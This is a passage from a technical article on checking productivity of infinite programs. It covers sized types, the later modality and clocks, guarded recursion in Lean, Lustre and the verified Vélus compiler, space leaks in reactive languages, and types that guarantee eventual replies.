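The compiler checks `map` by the same rule. Given an input `x :: xs` of size i + 1, the rest `xs` has size i, so `map f xs` has size i and `f x :: map f xs` has size i + 1. This fails for `map2` because it also takes `xs` apart, and `xs` has no elements if i is 0. So `map2` can only have the type `(a -> b) -> Stream ∞ a -> Stream ∞ b`, which requires a complete stream. The self-reference inside `nats2` has only size i, so the compiler rejects `nats2`. It also rejects the stalling stream `a = 1 :: tail a`, because `tail` needs an input of size i + 1.

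The numbered server that failed the guardedness check would type-check if `renumber` had the type `Server i -> Server i`, though nested calls to `renumber` would still accumulate.

Sizes also explain why the copattern version of the Fibonacci numbers passes in Agda. The tail of a stream of size i can have any size j smaller than i. The equation `tail (tail fib) = zipWith (+) fib (tail fib)` defines the stream left after taking two tails, so its right side must have size k, where k < j < i. The compiler can use `fib` at size k, and it can use `fib` at size j and take its tail, which also has size k. `zipWith` preserves size, so the result has size k as required, and both uses of `fib` are at sizes smaller than i.

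The same annotations work for data, where a size is an upper limit on a value instead of a lower one. *Practical Sized Typing for Coq* gives the example of a division function, `div`, that calls itself on the result of a subtraction, `minus`. Rocq checks the code of `minus` to confirm that the result is part of the original number. When the first number is zero, `minus` can return either that number or a new 0. Both versions always give the same result, but Rocq accepts `div` only if `minus` returns the original number. If `minus` has the type `Nat i -> Nat -> Nat i`, which means that its result is no larger than its first argument, `div` passes with either version, so a programmer can rewrite `minus` without breaking code elsewhere.

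### The contradiction in Agda

Agda lets programmers write sizes themselves and define functions by recursion on them. In April 2020, Andrew Pitts reported that sized types allow a proof that true equals false. He was writing in a mailing-list thread that began with a question from Eremondi (2020), *Nat Fuel vs Sized Types (and other Sized Type questions)*. Pitts and his co-authors had just used sized types in a paper and saw no way to avoid them. Eremondi decided to go back to guardedness checks or to "fuel", a number that limits how many steps a function may take.

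The size ∞ causes the fault. Agda counts ∞ as smaller than itself, which is convenient because the tail of a complete stream is also complete. But recursion on sizes is safe only if every descending chain of sizes ends, and the chain ∞ > ∞ > ∞ > … never ends.

An issue report from 2014 for MiniAgda, an experimental language with sized types, shows how little code a contradiction takes. The report, MiniAgda's *Coinductive records are also treated as inductive by termination checker*, contains a program that looks like this in simplified notation:

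```
data R (i : Size) = Delay ((j < i) -> R j)

inh : (i : Size) -> R i
inh i = Delay (\j -> inh j)

elim : R ∞ -> Empty
elim (Delay r) = elim (r ∞)

absurd : Empty
absurd = elim (inh ∞)
```

A value of `R i` holds a value of `R j` for every size j below i. `inh` constructs a value of `R i` for each i and passes the check because it calls itself at the smaller size j. `elim` passes because `r ∞` is part of its argument, and `r ∞` is legal only because ∞ counts as smaller than itself. `Empty` has no values, so `absurd` proves a contradiction. Running `absurd` would unwrap `inh ∞` forever. The compiler accepts both functions because it treats `R` as codata in `inh` and as data in `elim`.

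In October 2020, Rusu's *slightly wrong sized datatype definition leads to proof of False* presented a similar contradiction in Agda. Rusu meant to define the natural numbers with sizes, and Agda accepted the definition as ordinary data. Recursion on sizes then produced a "natural number" of size ∞ that was its own successor. Agda assumes that no value of a data type can contain itself, so this number yielded a proof of `False`.

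Andrea Vezzosi, replying to Rusu, blamed both the order on sizes and Agda's assumption about values that contain themselves. He thought the type really described the natural numbers plus a point at infinity, which can be its own successor without contradiction. He added that using sizes as freely as Agda allows blurs the line between data and codata, but doesn't necessarily make a system unsound. Rusu answered that Agda programmers are usually advised to declare data one way and codata another, and to use sizes only to show termination or productivity.

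Agda still has sized types, but its safe mode has excluded them since version 2.6.2. A programmer can use them to find out whether a definition is productive, but the compiler's acceptance doesn't count as proof the way it does with the guardedness check.

### What sized types cost in Rocq

The Rocq design in *Practical Sized Typing for Coq* avoids Agda's difficulty by having the compiler infer every size. The source language doesn't change, because requiring users to annotate all their old code was unacceptable. The compiler first gives each data and codata type a fresh size variable. While it compares types, it collects constraints, for instance that one size can't exceed another. It then arranges the constraints in a graph and looks for a cycle that would make some size smaller than itself. If there is none, the definition passes.

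The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of constraints. To limit that time, the compiler infers sizes for one top-level definition at a time, and a size can only be a variable, a successor such as i + 1, or ∞. These sizes can express that a function preserves size, but they are too limited for the greatest-common-divisor function in Rocq's standard library, which passes the existing termination check but fails the sized one. A richer language of sizes would make inference much slower, so the prototype lets users switch on both checks and accepts a definition that passes either.

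In *Is Sized Typing for Coq Practical?* (2023), Jonathan Chan, Yufeng Li and William Bowman reported a severe slowdown when compiling parts of Coq's standard library, and traced it to the size inference algorithm. They concluded that size inference can't practically replace Coq's existing check if old code has to work without annotations. A new language that asked programmers to write the sizes would not have this problem.

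### The later modality

Hiroshi Nakano proposed the later modality in 2000. If A is a type, ▷A is the type of values of type A that become available one step from now. Atkey and McBride suggest thinking of them as values that arrive tomorrow. For a stream, a step is the construction of one element, so the head is available today and the tail tomorrow:

```
Str a = a × ▷(Str a)

(::) : a -> ▷(Str a) -> Str a
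head : Str a -> a
tail : Str a -> ▷(Str a)
fix  : (▷a -> a) -> a
```

Two operations move between steps. If `e` has type A, then `delay e` has type ▷A. The code inside `delay` runs one step in the future, and there `adv x` opens a value `x : ▷A` that existed before the step. Outside a `delay`, nothing can open `x`. (Many papers use a different but related pair of operations.)

All self-reference goes through `fix`, which passes a function its own result one step late: `fix f = f (delay (fix f))`. In an ordinary functional language, `fix` has type `(a -> a) -> a`, so applying it to the identity function gives `loop`, which has every type. To build `loop`, Nakano's `fix` would need a function of type `▷a -> a` for every type `a`. No such function exists from `▷False` to `False`, so `fix` doesn't produce a contradiction.

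Clouston, Bizjak and colleagues (2016), in *The Guarded Lambda-Calculus*, start with a stream that alternates between 1 and 0:

```
toggle = 1 :: 0 :: toggle

toggle = fix (\t -> 1 :: delay (0 :: t))
```

The second line is the typed version, where `t` stands for the self-reference and has type `▷(Str Nat)`. The constructor `::` takes a delayed stream on its right, so `0 :: t` has type `Str Nat`. Applying `delay` turns this into a delayed stream, so it can follow the 1. The whole function has type `▷(Str Nat) -> Str Nat`, which is what `fix` requires.

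Next comes a function that takes elements alternately from two streams:

```
interleave (x :: xs) ys = x :: interleave ys xs

interleave : Str a -> ▷(Str a) -> Str a
interleave = fix (\g s t -> head s :: delay ((adv g) (adv t) (tail s)))
```

The function uses the head of `s` immediately but doesn't use `t` until the next step, so its type makes `s` an ordinary stream and `t` a delayed one. Inside the `delay`, `adv g` is the function itself, `adv t` is an ordinary stream, and `tail s` is a delayed one, so the recursive call's arguments have the right types. `interleave` could also have the type `Str a -> Str a -> Str a`, but that type would hide the difference in timing, which the next example depends on.

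Fold a strip of paper in half again and again in the same direction, then open it out. The creases turn left or right in a pattern that begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 if 1 stands for left. This is the paperfolding sequence, and two definitions of it look equally plausible:

```
folds = interleave toggle folds
bad   = interleave bad toggle
```

In typed form, `folds` is `fix (\s -> interleave toggle s)`. The self-reference `s` has type `▷(Str Nat)`, the type `interleave` accepts as its second argument. In `bad`, the self-reference is the first argument, where `interleave` needs a stream that is available now, so the compiler reports a type error. The error is justified because the first element of `bad` is defined as itself, so `bad` could be any number followed by the paperfolding sequence. The guardedness check rejects both `folds` and `bad`.

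The modality also supplies the type that `merge` was missing. If `f` has type `a -> a -> ▷(Str a) -> Str a`, then `f x y s = s` is a type error, because `s` is a delayed stream and the result must be available now. The bodies `(x + y) :: s` and `x :: delay (map (+ y) (adv s))` both type-check. `nats` becomes `fix (\s -> 0 :: delay (map suc (adv s)))`, and `map` needs no special registration.

Servers work the same way if the function after each command returns a value of type `▷Server`. The server that searches for its answer by trial and error would then fail to type-check, because after an unsuccessful attempt it must return a `Server` immediately, but its reference to itself only provides one a step later.

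Clouston and colleagues found that most productive definitions need only a `delay` or its equivalent in the obvious places. Their exceptions include a definition of the Thue–Morse sequence, a stream of zeros and ones:

```
thue = 0 :: tail (h thue)

h (0 :: s) = 0 :: 1 :: h s
h (1 :: s) = 1 :: 0 :: h s
```

This works only because `h` produces two elements for each one it reads. `tail` removes one of them, and the other lets the stream continue. The type `Str Nat -> Str Nat` doesn't record that `h` produces more than it reads. The identity function also has this type, and using it in place of `h` would make `thue` stall after the 0. Unfolding the definition once gives `thue = 0 :: 1 :: h (tail (h thue))`, which type-checks because it no longer depends on the extra output.

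A related stream, the Fibonacci word, shows that types sometimes can't determine whether a program is productive. Its helper function replaces 0 with 0, 1 and replaces 1 with a single 0. The same form of definition is productive when it starts from 0 but stalls after the first element when it starts from 1, even though the two programs differ only in that digit and have the same types throughout.

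### Clocks and functions that read ahead

One simple and harmless function does not type-check at all:

```
every2nd (x :: y :: xs) = x :: every2nd xs
```

`every2nd` is productive when applied to a complete stream, because each output takes two elements of input. But as a function from `Str a` to `Str a`, it would have to deliver its second output after one step, and that output is the third input, which arrives after two steps. In the typed version, the programmer would have to write `adv (tail (adv (tail s)))` inside a single `delay`. This doesn't type-check, because the argument of the outer `adv` must already be available before the `delay`, but it contains the inner `adv`, which works only inside the `delay`.

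The types therefore enforce causality as well as productivity. This restriction is useful in languages for reactive programs, which respond to input as it arrives, but it is unnecessary for a function on finished streams. The compiler still can't just drop it, because `every2nd` can make a stream defined in terms of itself stall. For example, the stream `J = 0 :: 1 :: even J`, where `even` is another name for `every2nd`, stalls after four elements.

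With only ▷, a program also can't read a finite part of a stream. Atkey and McBride try to write `take n s`, which returns the first n elements of s as a list. After the first element, the program has only a delayed stream, but `take` needs one that is available now. The program can construct an infinite stream but can't extract its second element for immediate use.

Their solution distinguishes streams under construction from finished ones. Every ▷ now carries a clock, written κ, and `Str κ a` is a stream whose elements arrive at the ticks of κ. A finished stream works on every clock:

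```
Str κ a  = a × ▷κ (Str κ a)
Stream a = ∀κ. Str κ a

force : (∀κ. ▷κ A) -> (∀κ. A)
```

The operation `force` removes a delay, but only from a value that exists on all clocks. The informal justification is that a clock counts down, and if a value is one tick away on every clock, one can choose a clock that still has a tick left. With `force`, the tail of a finished stream is again a finished stream, available at once. `take` then type-checks, and so does this:

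```
every2nd : Stream a -> Stream a
every2nd s = Λκ. (fix (\g s -> head s :: delay ((adv g) (tail (tail s))))) s
```

`Λκ` introduces a new clock for the output. The input is finished and isn't tied to that clock, so the function can take two tails within one tick.

A side condition keeps this from admitting `J`. The programmer may write `Λκ. e` only if no variable used in `e` has κ in its type. In the definition of `J`, the self-reference has type `▷κ (Str κ Nat)`, so the program can't present it as a finished stream, and `every2nd` accepts nothing else. Clocks also distinguish the two mapping functions:

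```
map  : ∀κ. (a -> b) -> Str κ a -> Str κ b
map2 : (a -> b) -> Stream a -> Stream b
```

The type of `map` puts its input and output on the same clock, element for element, so the definition of `nats` can use it. `map2` requires a finished input, which `nats2` cannot provide.

A program can use both clocked and finished streams. For example, Atkey and McBride give a type to the function that runs a stream processor. The function's output is on the same clock as the processor's writes, while its input is a finished stream because the processor may read any finite number of elements between two ticks of that clock.

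Clocks appear in a type only while a stream is being built. Code that uses the finished stream works with the type `Stream a`, which has no ▷ and no clock. Atkey and McBride prove that `Stream a` corresponds exactly to the usual type of streams in their model, and they contrast this with sized types, which impose a similar discipline on the whole program. Clouston and colleagues get the same effect with a single clock. They write `■A` for values of type `A` that are available in full, and `every2nd` takes an argument of type `■(Str a)`.

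### Types as sequences of approximations

Clouston and colleagues justify their rules with a mathematical model called the topos of trees. In this model, a type is a sequence of sets X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, where Xₙ contains what is known about a value after n steps. A restriction map from each Xₙ₊₁ to Xₙ discards what the latest step added. For streams of numbers, X₁ is the set of single numbers, X₂ the set of pairs, X₃ the set of triples, and the restriction map drops the last number.

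A function from X to Y consists of one function from Xₙ to Yₙ for each n. These must agree with the restriction maps, so forgetting a step and then applying the function gives the same result as applying the function and then forgetting a step. For streams, this means that the first n outputs depend only on the first n inputs. `every2nd` is not such a function, because its second output is the third input.

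The type ▷X is the same sequence moved along by one place. Its first set contains a single dummy element, and its set number n + 1 is Xₙ. The shift explains why `fix` always succeeds. Take the function behind `nats`, which adds one to every element of its argument and puts 0 in front:

| Step | What the function receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the dummy element | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 |
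| 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |

At the first step the function needs no earlier result, and at each later step it receives exactly what it returned one step earlier. There is no choice at any step, so the result is unique. The model also shows why nobody can write a function from `▷False` to `False`. The first set for `▷False` contains the dummy element, but all the sets for `False` are empty, so the function would have no element to map it to.

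A finished stream consists of one element from each set, where each element is the restriction of the next. For streams of numbers, these are the ordinary infinite sequences. Both ■ and the quantifier over clocks produce the type of finished streams, and a function on this type may read any position in the stream.

Clouston and colleagues use the model to prove that every closed program in their calculus evaluates to a value. They also observe that `Str a` is both the data type and the codata type for its equation. The ▷ in front of the self-reference removes the difference between the two. Vezzosi makes a similar remark about sizes in Agda.

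### Guarded recursion in Lean

For most of its history, people have used the later modality on paper. *Garlene* (Stepanenko, Bahr and Møgelberg, September 2026) states that no major proof assistant directly supports it. The best-known implementation, Guarded Cubical Agda, is in practice a separate proof assistant that nobody maintains any more. Iris, a large framework for proving programs correct, has a later modality in its logic but doesn't support the `delay` and `adv` style of programming.

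Garlene adds that style to Lean without changing Lean itself. It represents a small guarded language as data inside Lean, with its own type checker and its own logic. A user declares types, programs and theorems with the commands `gtype`, `gdef` and `gtheorem`. The guarded version of the delay monad, for computations that may never finish, takes one line:

```
gtype Delay (A : TYPE) := ν X. [A] ⊕ ▶X
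```

A value of type `Delay A` is either a result of type A, available now, or another `Delay A` one step later. The definition requires only that the self-reference X appear under ▶, Garlene's symbol for the modality. Programs that use the type need no separate termination or guardedness check.

To type-check `delay` and `adv`, Garlene sorts the variables in scope into frames, one for each step. Entering a `delay` adds an empty frame, and `adv` goes back to an earlier one. A self-reference introduced by `fix` has a delayed type, so a program can open it only after entering at least one new frame.

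Proofs follow the same pattern. A rule called Löb induction allows one to assume ▷P when proving a statement P, where ▷P means that P holds one step later. Stepanenko and colleagues apply the rule to a function that applies `f` to the result of a delayed computation. They prove that if `f` returns its argument unchanged, so does the whole function. If the computation already has a result, this is immediate. Otherwise, both sides of the equation are delayed computations, and comparing them one step later is enough, because the assumption applies there.

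Garlene also contains the model of finite approximations, built in Lean, with a proof that every theorem of the guarded logic holds in the model. This lets users export results to ordinary Lean. Within the guarded logic, ▷P doesn't imply P. But once a user has proved ▷P with no assumptions, it holds at every step, so the export can drop the ▷.

The larger of the two case studies needs a type that ordinary data and codata declarations can't express. It gives a meaning to each program of a small language with functions and unrestricted recursion, and the meanings belong to a type that satisfies this equation:

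```
Dom ≅ Nat + 1 + ▷Dom + ▷(Dom -> Dom)
```

`Dom` appears to the left of an arrow in its own definition. Total languages normally forbid this because it would let a program apply itself to itself and loop. The ▷ makes it safe because each self-application uses up a step. Stepanenko and colleagues prove that if the meaning of a program reaches the simplest possible result after some number of steps, then running the program reaches that result too. Mathematicians already knew this theorem, but now a proof assistant checks it. Large language models filled in some of the long, repetitive proofs, while people wrote all the important theorem statements.

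Garlene is not yet suited to writing servers. It has only simple types, so a command's response type can't depend on the command, as it does in a command-response tree. It also has a single global clock and no operation for finished streams inside the language, so users can't yet write `every2nd`. Stepanenko and colleagues plan to extend Garlene to codata, either with several clocks or by working through the model.

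### Types that fit productivity exactly

In *Staying Productive Under the Palm Trees*, Cerda and Dal Lago (2026) derive delays from graded types, a more general kind of type that gives each function argument a grade describing how the function uses it. Their grades are the natural numbers and ∞, and each grade is the earliest step at which the function needs the argument. Grade 0 means immediately, grade 2 means two steps from now, and ∞ means never.

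Grades combine by two rules. If a function uses an argument in two places, the argument takes the smaller grade, so an argument needed at steps 0 and 3 has grade 0. If one use is nested inside another, the grades add, so a delay of 1 inside a delay of 2 makes a delay of 3. Mathematicians call this arithmetic of minimum and addition the tropical semiring.

Cerda and Dal Lago's first type system lets a type refer to itself only at grade 1 or higher. The tail of a stream has grade 1. The operator for self-reference accepts only functions that need their argument at grade 1 or higher. This rules out `loop`, because the function that returns its argument needs it at grade 0. They then define ▷A in terms of grade 1 and recover Nakano's `fix`. They prove that every program with a type in this system is productive.

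The system also enforces causality, but grades can get around this restriction without requiring finished streams. For example, a function that combines elements in pairs needs two inputs for every output. Its type can have the input stream deliver one element per step and the output stream one every two steps. Steps here measure observations rather than computing time, so a single observation can still take any number of evaluation steps.

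The second system gives types to programs of the pure lambda calculus, a minimal language with only variables, functions and function application. Its types can record that a program needs the same argument at several types, each after its own delay. They may also be infinite, as long as every self-reference has a positive grade. Cerda and Dal Lago prove that, with one restriction on types that ignore an argument, a program has a type in this system if and only if it is productive.

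A compiler can't use such a system to check programs. Productivity of lambda terms is Π⁰₂-complete, just like productivity of streams, so no algorithm can decide which programs have a type. Programmers can't supply the type as a certificate either, because a type may be an infinite object. The proof constructs it in finite stages. The stage-0 typing covers only the first piece of output, and each further stage covers one more layer. A program is productive exactly when all the stages exist, and no finite number of them is enough to prove that it is productive.

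### What the main systems support

Lean's kernel has data types but no codata types. Users can define coinductive predicates, but these are statements, not infinite values, so a library has to construct streams and command-response trees out of other types. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, represents a stream as a function from positions to elements. `nats` is then the function that returns n at position n, and Lean's ordinary termination check is enough to show that every element exists.

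| System | Codata types | Usual check for self-reference | Sized types | Later modality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocq | yes, in constructor or observation style | guardedness check | research prototype only | in the logic of the Iris framework |
| Agda | yes, as records with observations | guardedness and termination check | yes, with a known contradiction; excluded from safe mode | `--guarded` option; Guarded Cubical Agda is unmaintained |
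| Idris 2 | yes, with `Inf` | guardedness check | no | no |
| Isabelle | yes | syntactic check, extended by registered friends | no | not built in |
| Lean | none in the kernel; libraries construct them | termination check on the functions that represent codata | no | Garlene library |

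## Guaranteeing timely replies and bounded memory

A server that passes a productivity check can still take an hour to complete a single step, run out of memory after a week, or keep issuing commands while one client waits forever.

### Bounding the time of each step

Engineers who program flight controllers bound the time each step takes by giving up most of the features of a general-purpose language. Lustre, introduced in 1987, is a synchronous language, meaning all the streams in a program advance together in cycles. Like Turner's operating system, a Lustre program is a function from input streams to output streams. The compiler turns it into a step function that runs once per cycle.

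Bourke, Brun and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Compiler for Lustre*, use a counter as their first example. A simpler version is:

```
node counter(inc: int; reset: bool) returns (n: int)
let
  n = if reset then 0 else (0 fby n) + inc;
tel
```

A node is a function on streams. The operator `fby`, short for "followed by", delays a stream by one cycle, so `0 fby n` is 0 in the first cycle and the previous value of `n` in every later one:

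| Cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `inc` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `reset` | false | false | false | true | false |
| `0 fby n` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| `n` | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The compiler reserves one memory cell, `c`, which starts at 0, and produces a step function with two assignments:

```
step(inc, reset):
  n := if reset then 0 else c + inc
  c := n
```

The counter needs one stored integer and a few operations per cycle, however long it runs. In a larger program, every `fby` gets its own cell, and a call to another node becomes a call to that node's step function. Step functions contain no loops and nodes can't call themselves, so the memory and the maximum number of operations per cycle are fixed before the program starts.

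The ban on recursion limits what programmers can define themselves. In *Functional Stream Semantics for a Synchronous Block-Diagram Compiler*, Bourke, Jeanmaire and Pouzet give the example of restarting a node whenever some condition holds. A programmer could write this as a recursive function on streams, but such functions can't in general run in bounded time and memory, so compilers for embedded software reject them. Languages like Lustre provide restarting as a built-in operation instead.

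Lustre also has to reject programs that would need an ever-growing buffer to combine streams. The expression `x when k` keeps the values of `x` from the cycles in which `k` is true. Suppose `k` is true in cycles 0, 2, 4 and so on, and a programmer writes `x + (x when k)`. This adds value n of `x` to value 2n of `x`. Value 2n doesn't arrive until cycle 2n, so the program would have to store about n values by then, and that number would grow forever. Lustre's types therefore include a clock, which records the cycles in which a stream has a value. The two streams here have different clocks, so the compiler rejects the sum.

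### The causality check

The assignments in a step function need an order. The compiler sorts the equations so that each variable gets its value before another equation reads it. Variables defined by `fby` work the other way round, because the other equations must read the old value before the step function overwrites it. If some equations depend on each other in a circle, there is no valid order and the compiler rejects the program:

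```
x = y + 1;
y = x - 1;
```

Any number x satisfies these equations, so they don't determine an output. If the second equation is instead `y = 0 fby x`, the compiler accepts the program, and `x` is 1, 2, 3 and so on. A circular definition is legal if the circle passes through a delay, which is also the rule for `fix` and the later modality.

Compiler writers call this test a causality check, although Lustre programs are already causal in the usual sense because no operator reads future input. The check ensures that no value depends on itself within one cycle. Without it, `x` could wait for `y` while `y` waited for `x`, and the controller would deadlock. *Synchronous Functional Programming*, by Caspi, Hamon and Pouzet, describes Lucid Synchrone, which extends Lustre's model with functions that take other functions as arguments and uses a special type system to detect such deadlocks.

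Like the guardedness check, the causality check rejects some good programs. Suppose the node `both(a, b)` returns its two arguments unchanged:

```
(x, y) = both(1, x);
```

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 1. But the step function for `both` can't start until it has both arguments, and one of them is its own result. The first Lustre compilers removed this circular dependency by copying the equations of every node into its callers. A compiler that translates each node separately has to reject the program. *A Constructive State-based Semantics and Interpreter for a Synchronous Data-flow Language* (Colaço, Mendler and colleagues, 2023) presents an interpreter for Scade, the industrial descendant of Lustre. One of the interpreter's listed uses is running correct models that the compiler rejects.

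### What Vélus proves about compiled controllers

Engineers use SCADE Suite, the commercial tool based on Lustre, to develop fly-by-wire controllers and monitoring software for power plants. The thesis *A denotational semantics for a verified synchronous compiler* (2024) links this adoption to the fixed bounds on time and memory. But because of a compiler bug, the compiled code could lack any property that engineers establish for the Lustre program.

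Vélus is a Lustre compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq. It translates Lustre into a subset of C, and CompCert, a verified C compiler, produces the assembly code. The main theorem has three conditions:

- Vélus accepts the program.
- The input streams have the right types.
- The rules of Lustre assign output streams to those inputs.

The assembly program then alternates forever between loading the next inputs and storing the corresponding outputs. The theorem therefore covers both productivity and the output values.

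The third condition can fail. Bourke, Jeanmaire and Pouzet describe a node that divides 42 by a countdown from 3. If nothing restarts the countdown in time, it reaches 0. Lustre's rules assign no output to a division by zero, so the theorem does not cover that run, and the processor may stop with an exception. They defined the language a second time, with errors as explicit values, and proved that the type and causality checks rule out every error except those from arithmetic and logical operations. They also showed that a simple check on the program text can sometimes rule out these errors.

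The theorem doesn't cover execution time, so somebody still has to work out how long the step function takes on the chosen processor and compare that with the length of a cycle. According to the Vélus repository, the theorem covers the entry point `main_proved`, but the optional `main_sync`, which is useful for testing, is unverified.

Few other groups have gone this far. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) discusses Copilot, a stream language for programs that monitor other systems. Copilot's core is very similar to Lustre's, but the report estimates that building a verified Copilot compiler would take considerable resources, whether developers adapted Vélus or started from scratch.

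Lustre suits an engine controller better than the request server. Vélus supports fixed-size numbers and enumerations, but requests and answers are text of any length. A call to the tool also lasts many cycles, so the programmer would have to bring back the waiting states that the command-response tree made unnecessary.

### Keeping old input out of memory

Functional reactive programming is a more flexible way to write programs that respond to input. It is based on signals, which are values that change over time, such as the position of a mouse. Programs can pass signals to functions and put signals inside other signals.

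This freedom makes memory harder to control. Bahr, Graulund and Møgelberg (2019), in *Simply RaTT*, distinguish two kinds of space leak, in which a program keeps allocating memory without releasing it. An explicit leak is visible in the code, for example when a server adds every request to a list. An implicit leak comes from the way the language runs the program. Bahr (2025), in *Simple Modal Types for Functional Reactive Programming*, gives a one-line example:

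```
addHead xs = map (\x -> x + head xs) xs
```

`addHead` should add the first value of a signal to every value. Given 5, 6, 7, it should produce 10, 11, 12. It only needs to remember the 5. But the function passed to `map` refers to `xs`, the whole signal from its beginning, and each value links to the next, so after a million inputs, all million are still in memory. `addHead` is productive and causal, so neither of those checks detects the problem.

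Simply RaTT, a small language with a later modality and one global clock, prevents implicit leaks by always deleting old data. Its abstract machine has two stores. During a step, the program reads input and delayed computations from the "now" store and puts new delayed computations into the "later" store. At the end of the step, the machine deletes the whole "now" store, and the "later" store becomes the new "now" store.

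The type system restricts which variables the code inside a `delay` may use, so that no program tries to read deleted data. Numbers are stable, which means they can't contain references to either store, so a program may carry them from one step to the next. Streams, functions and delayed computations aren't stable, because they may contain such references. The compiler accepts `from n = n :: from (n + 1)`, which carries a number forward, and rejects `addHead`, which carries a stream. Bahr and colleagues prove that a well-typed program never tries to read data the machine has deleted.

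Simply RaTT also rejects `nats = 0 :: map suc nats`, but because of its running time rather than its productivity. Each element would take longer to compute than the last, as in the server with nested calls to `renumber`. This slowdown is called a time leak. Simply RaTT still allows explicit leaks. For example, a program can collect all its input, but it needs a list in its state to do so, where a reviewer can see it.

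The drawback is that `map` accepts only functions that are safe to use at any later time. These functions can't refer to signals, which excludes many useful programs. A single global clock also works poorly for servers and user interfaces, where input arrives at irregular times.

Async RaTT, the language Bahr and Møgelberg present in *Asynchronous Modal FRP* (2023), drops the global clock. Each delayed value has its own clock, which is a set of input channels, and becomes available when one of those channels receives input. The restrictions on variables remain, and they make combining signals laborious. A program that follows two signals must handle the case where the first updates, the case where the second does, and the case where both do. With n signals there are 2ⁿ − 1 cases, so five signals need 31.

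Bahr's newer language, Rizzo, drops these restrictions. A signal in Rizzo holds only its current value and a way to compute later ones. When input arrives, the machine overwrites the old value. Bahr proved in Lean that Rizzo programs are productive, causal and free of implicit space leaks. Stored signals take up time as well as memory, because the machine checks each one at every input, so Bahr recommends a form of memory management that removes unused signals immediately.

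Programmers have to be careful in return, because the meaning of `head xs` depends on when the program evaluates it. Rizzo accepts `addHead`, but by the time a later value arrives, `xs` is the current signal and `head xs` is that same value. Given 5, 6, 7, the program produces 10, 12, 14. To get 10, 11, 12, the programmer must read the first value immediately and store it:

```
addHead xs = let first = head xs
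             in map (\x -> x + first) xs
```

In ordinary functional programming, these two definitions are equal. A reviewer who replaces a name with its definition, which is normally harmless, can change what a Rizzo program does.

None of these languages gives a limit in bytes. One of Bahr's examples is a window with an "Add" button that creates another text field with each click, so its memory use grows as long as somebody keeps clicking. Lustre can fix the amount of memory in advance only because its programs can't create anything while they run.

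### How the guarded fixed point breaks "eventually"

With a later modality, the obvious type for McBride's finite run of "busy" responses is:

```
data Until a b = Now b
               | Wait a (▷(Until a b))
```

A value of this type delivers an `a` at every step until it delivers a `b`. The type is declared as data, so the number of `Wait`s ought to be finite. The type's name comes from linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about time. If the `a`s carry no information, "a until b" becomes "eventually b".

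The guarded fixed point destroys the promise. It has type `(▷a -> a) -> a`, and once we choose a value `busy`, the constructor `Wait busy` has exactly the type that `fix` accepts:

```
forever = fix (Wait busy)
        = Wait busy (delay forever)
        = Wait busy (delay (Wait busy (delay forever)))
```

The compiler accepts `forever`, which outputs "busy" at every step and never produces an answer. *Liveness in reactive programming with guarded recursion* (Bahr, Graulund and Møgelberg, 2020) traces the problem to the ▷ in the type. The ▷ removes the difference between data and codata, so `Until` contains infinite waits even though it is declared as `data`.

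In *Fair Reactive Programming*, Cave, Ferreira and colleagues solve this by leaving out `fix`. Their language has one operator for recursion on data and another for building codata, and neither can produce `forever`. They prove that evaluation ends at each step and that well-typed programs satisfy the guarantees in their types. One of their functions takes an event that will eventually deliver an `a`, along with a changing stream of functions from `a` to `b`, and eventually delivers a `b`. This guarantee is conditional, since the `b` may depend on the `a` arriving. Similarly, the request server's reply may depend on its tool responding.

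Without `fix`, every endless program has to take the form of a state and a step function. Bahr and colleagues consider this cumbersome, and their language, Lively RaTT, keeps `fix` by having two kinds of delay. Both last one step when the program runs. The first is the familiar ▷, which `fix` uses. The second, written ○, appears in the type that makes the promise:

```
data Until a b = Now b
               | Wait a (○(Until a b))
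```

`Wait busy` now needs an argument of type `○(Until a b)`, but `fix` supplies one of type `▷(Until a b)`. There is a function from ○A to ▷A for every type A, but in general there is no function from ▷A to ○A, so `fix (Wait busy)` is a type error.

The proof that this works can't rely on finite runs alone, because a finite run without an answer doesn't show whether the answer is late or will never come. The mathematical model behind Lively RaTT therefore adds stages that come after all the finite ones and describe the run as a whole. At the first of these stages, a value of type ▷A only has to be correct at every finite stage, and `forever` meets that condition. A value of type ○A must also be correct at the new stage itself, where an endless wait isn't a legal value of `Until`.

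Lively RaTT also discards old data, though one step later than Simply RaTT. It can therefore rule out both endless waiting and implicit space leaks in the same program. An example is a server that accepts at most one request per step and must eventually respond to each. The server can keep accepting requests while earlier responses are pending.

### Finite waiting inside an endless run

A promise to reply immediately is easier to test than a promise to reply eventually. Cave and colleagues describe a server whose type requires a response in the same step as the request, so a single missing response would prove a violation. If the server only has to reply eventually, a missing reply never proves a violation, however long the log, because the reply may still come. That guarantee has to come from the type or from a proof.

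Temporal logicians build these promises out of least and greatest fixed points. Data is the least solution of its type equation, and codata is the greatest. For something that must happen again and again forever, the least fixed point goes inside the greatest. The request server can use this pattern even without a later modality, in any total language that allows data inside codata:

```
codata Server = Read (Request -> Job)

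data Job = Call Query (Result -> Job)
         | Reply Answer (Unit -> Server)
```

`Server` is codata, so jobs can follow one another forever, but each `Job` is data, so every path through it is finite and must end in a `Reply`. When the whole tree was codata, the guardedness check accepted the server that retried its tool until the call succeeded. If the same loop is written as a `Job`, the checker rejects it because `retry req` calls itself with an unchanged argument after a failed call.

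The order of nesting matters because if data were on the outside and codata on the inside, only finitely many `Call`s could occur in the whole run. From some point on, the server would have to answer every request without using the tool.

Fair scheduling applies the pattern twice. Suppose a scheduler serves two streams of requests, A and B. Cave and colleagues define a type `Fair A B` whose values consist of zero or more As, then one or more Bs, then an A, after which the cycle starts again. The whole sequence is codata and repeats forever, while each run of As or Bs is data and must end. A scheduler that always serves A and ignores B type-checks as an ordinary stream, but not as a fair one. Lively RaTT has a similar type.

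Fairness promises less than the word suggests. One scheduler that appears in both papers serves more and more As between the Bs:

B, A, A, B, A, A, A, B, A, A, A, A, B, …

Every wait for a B is finite, so the type accepts the program. But there are two As after the first B, three after the second and 1,001 after the thousandth, so the waits have no upper bound.

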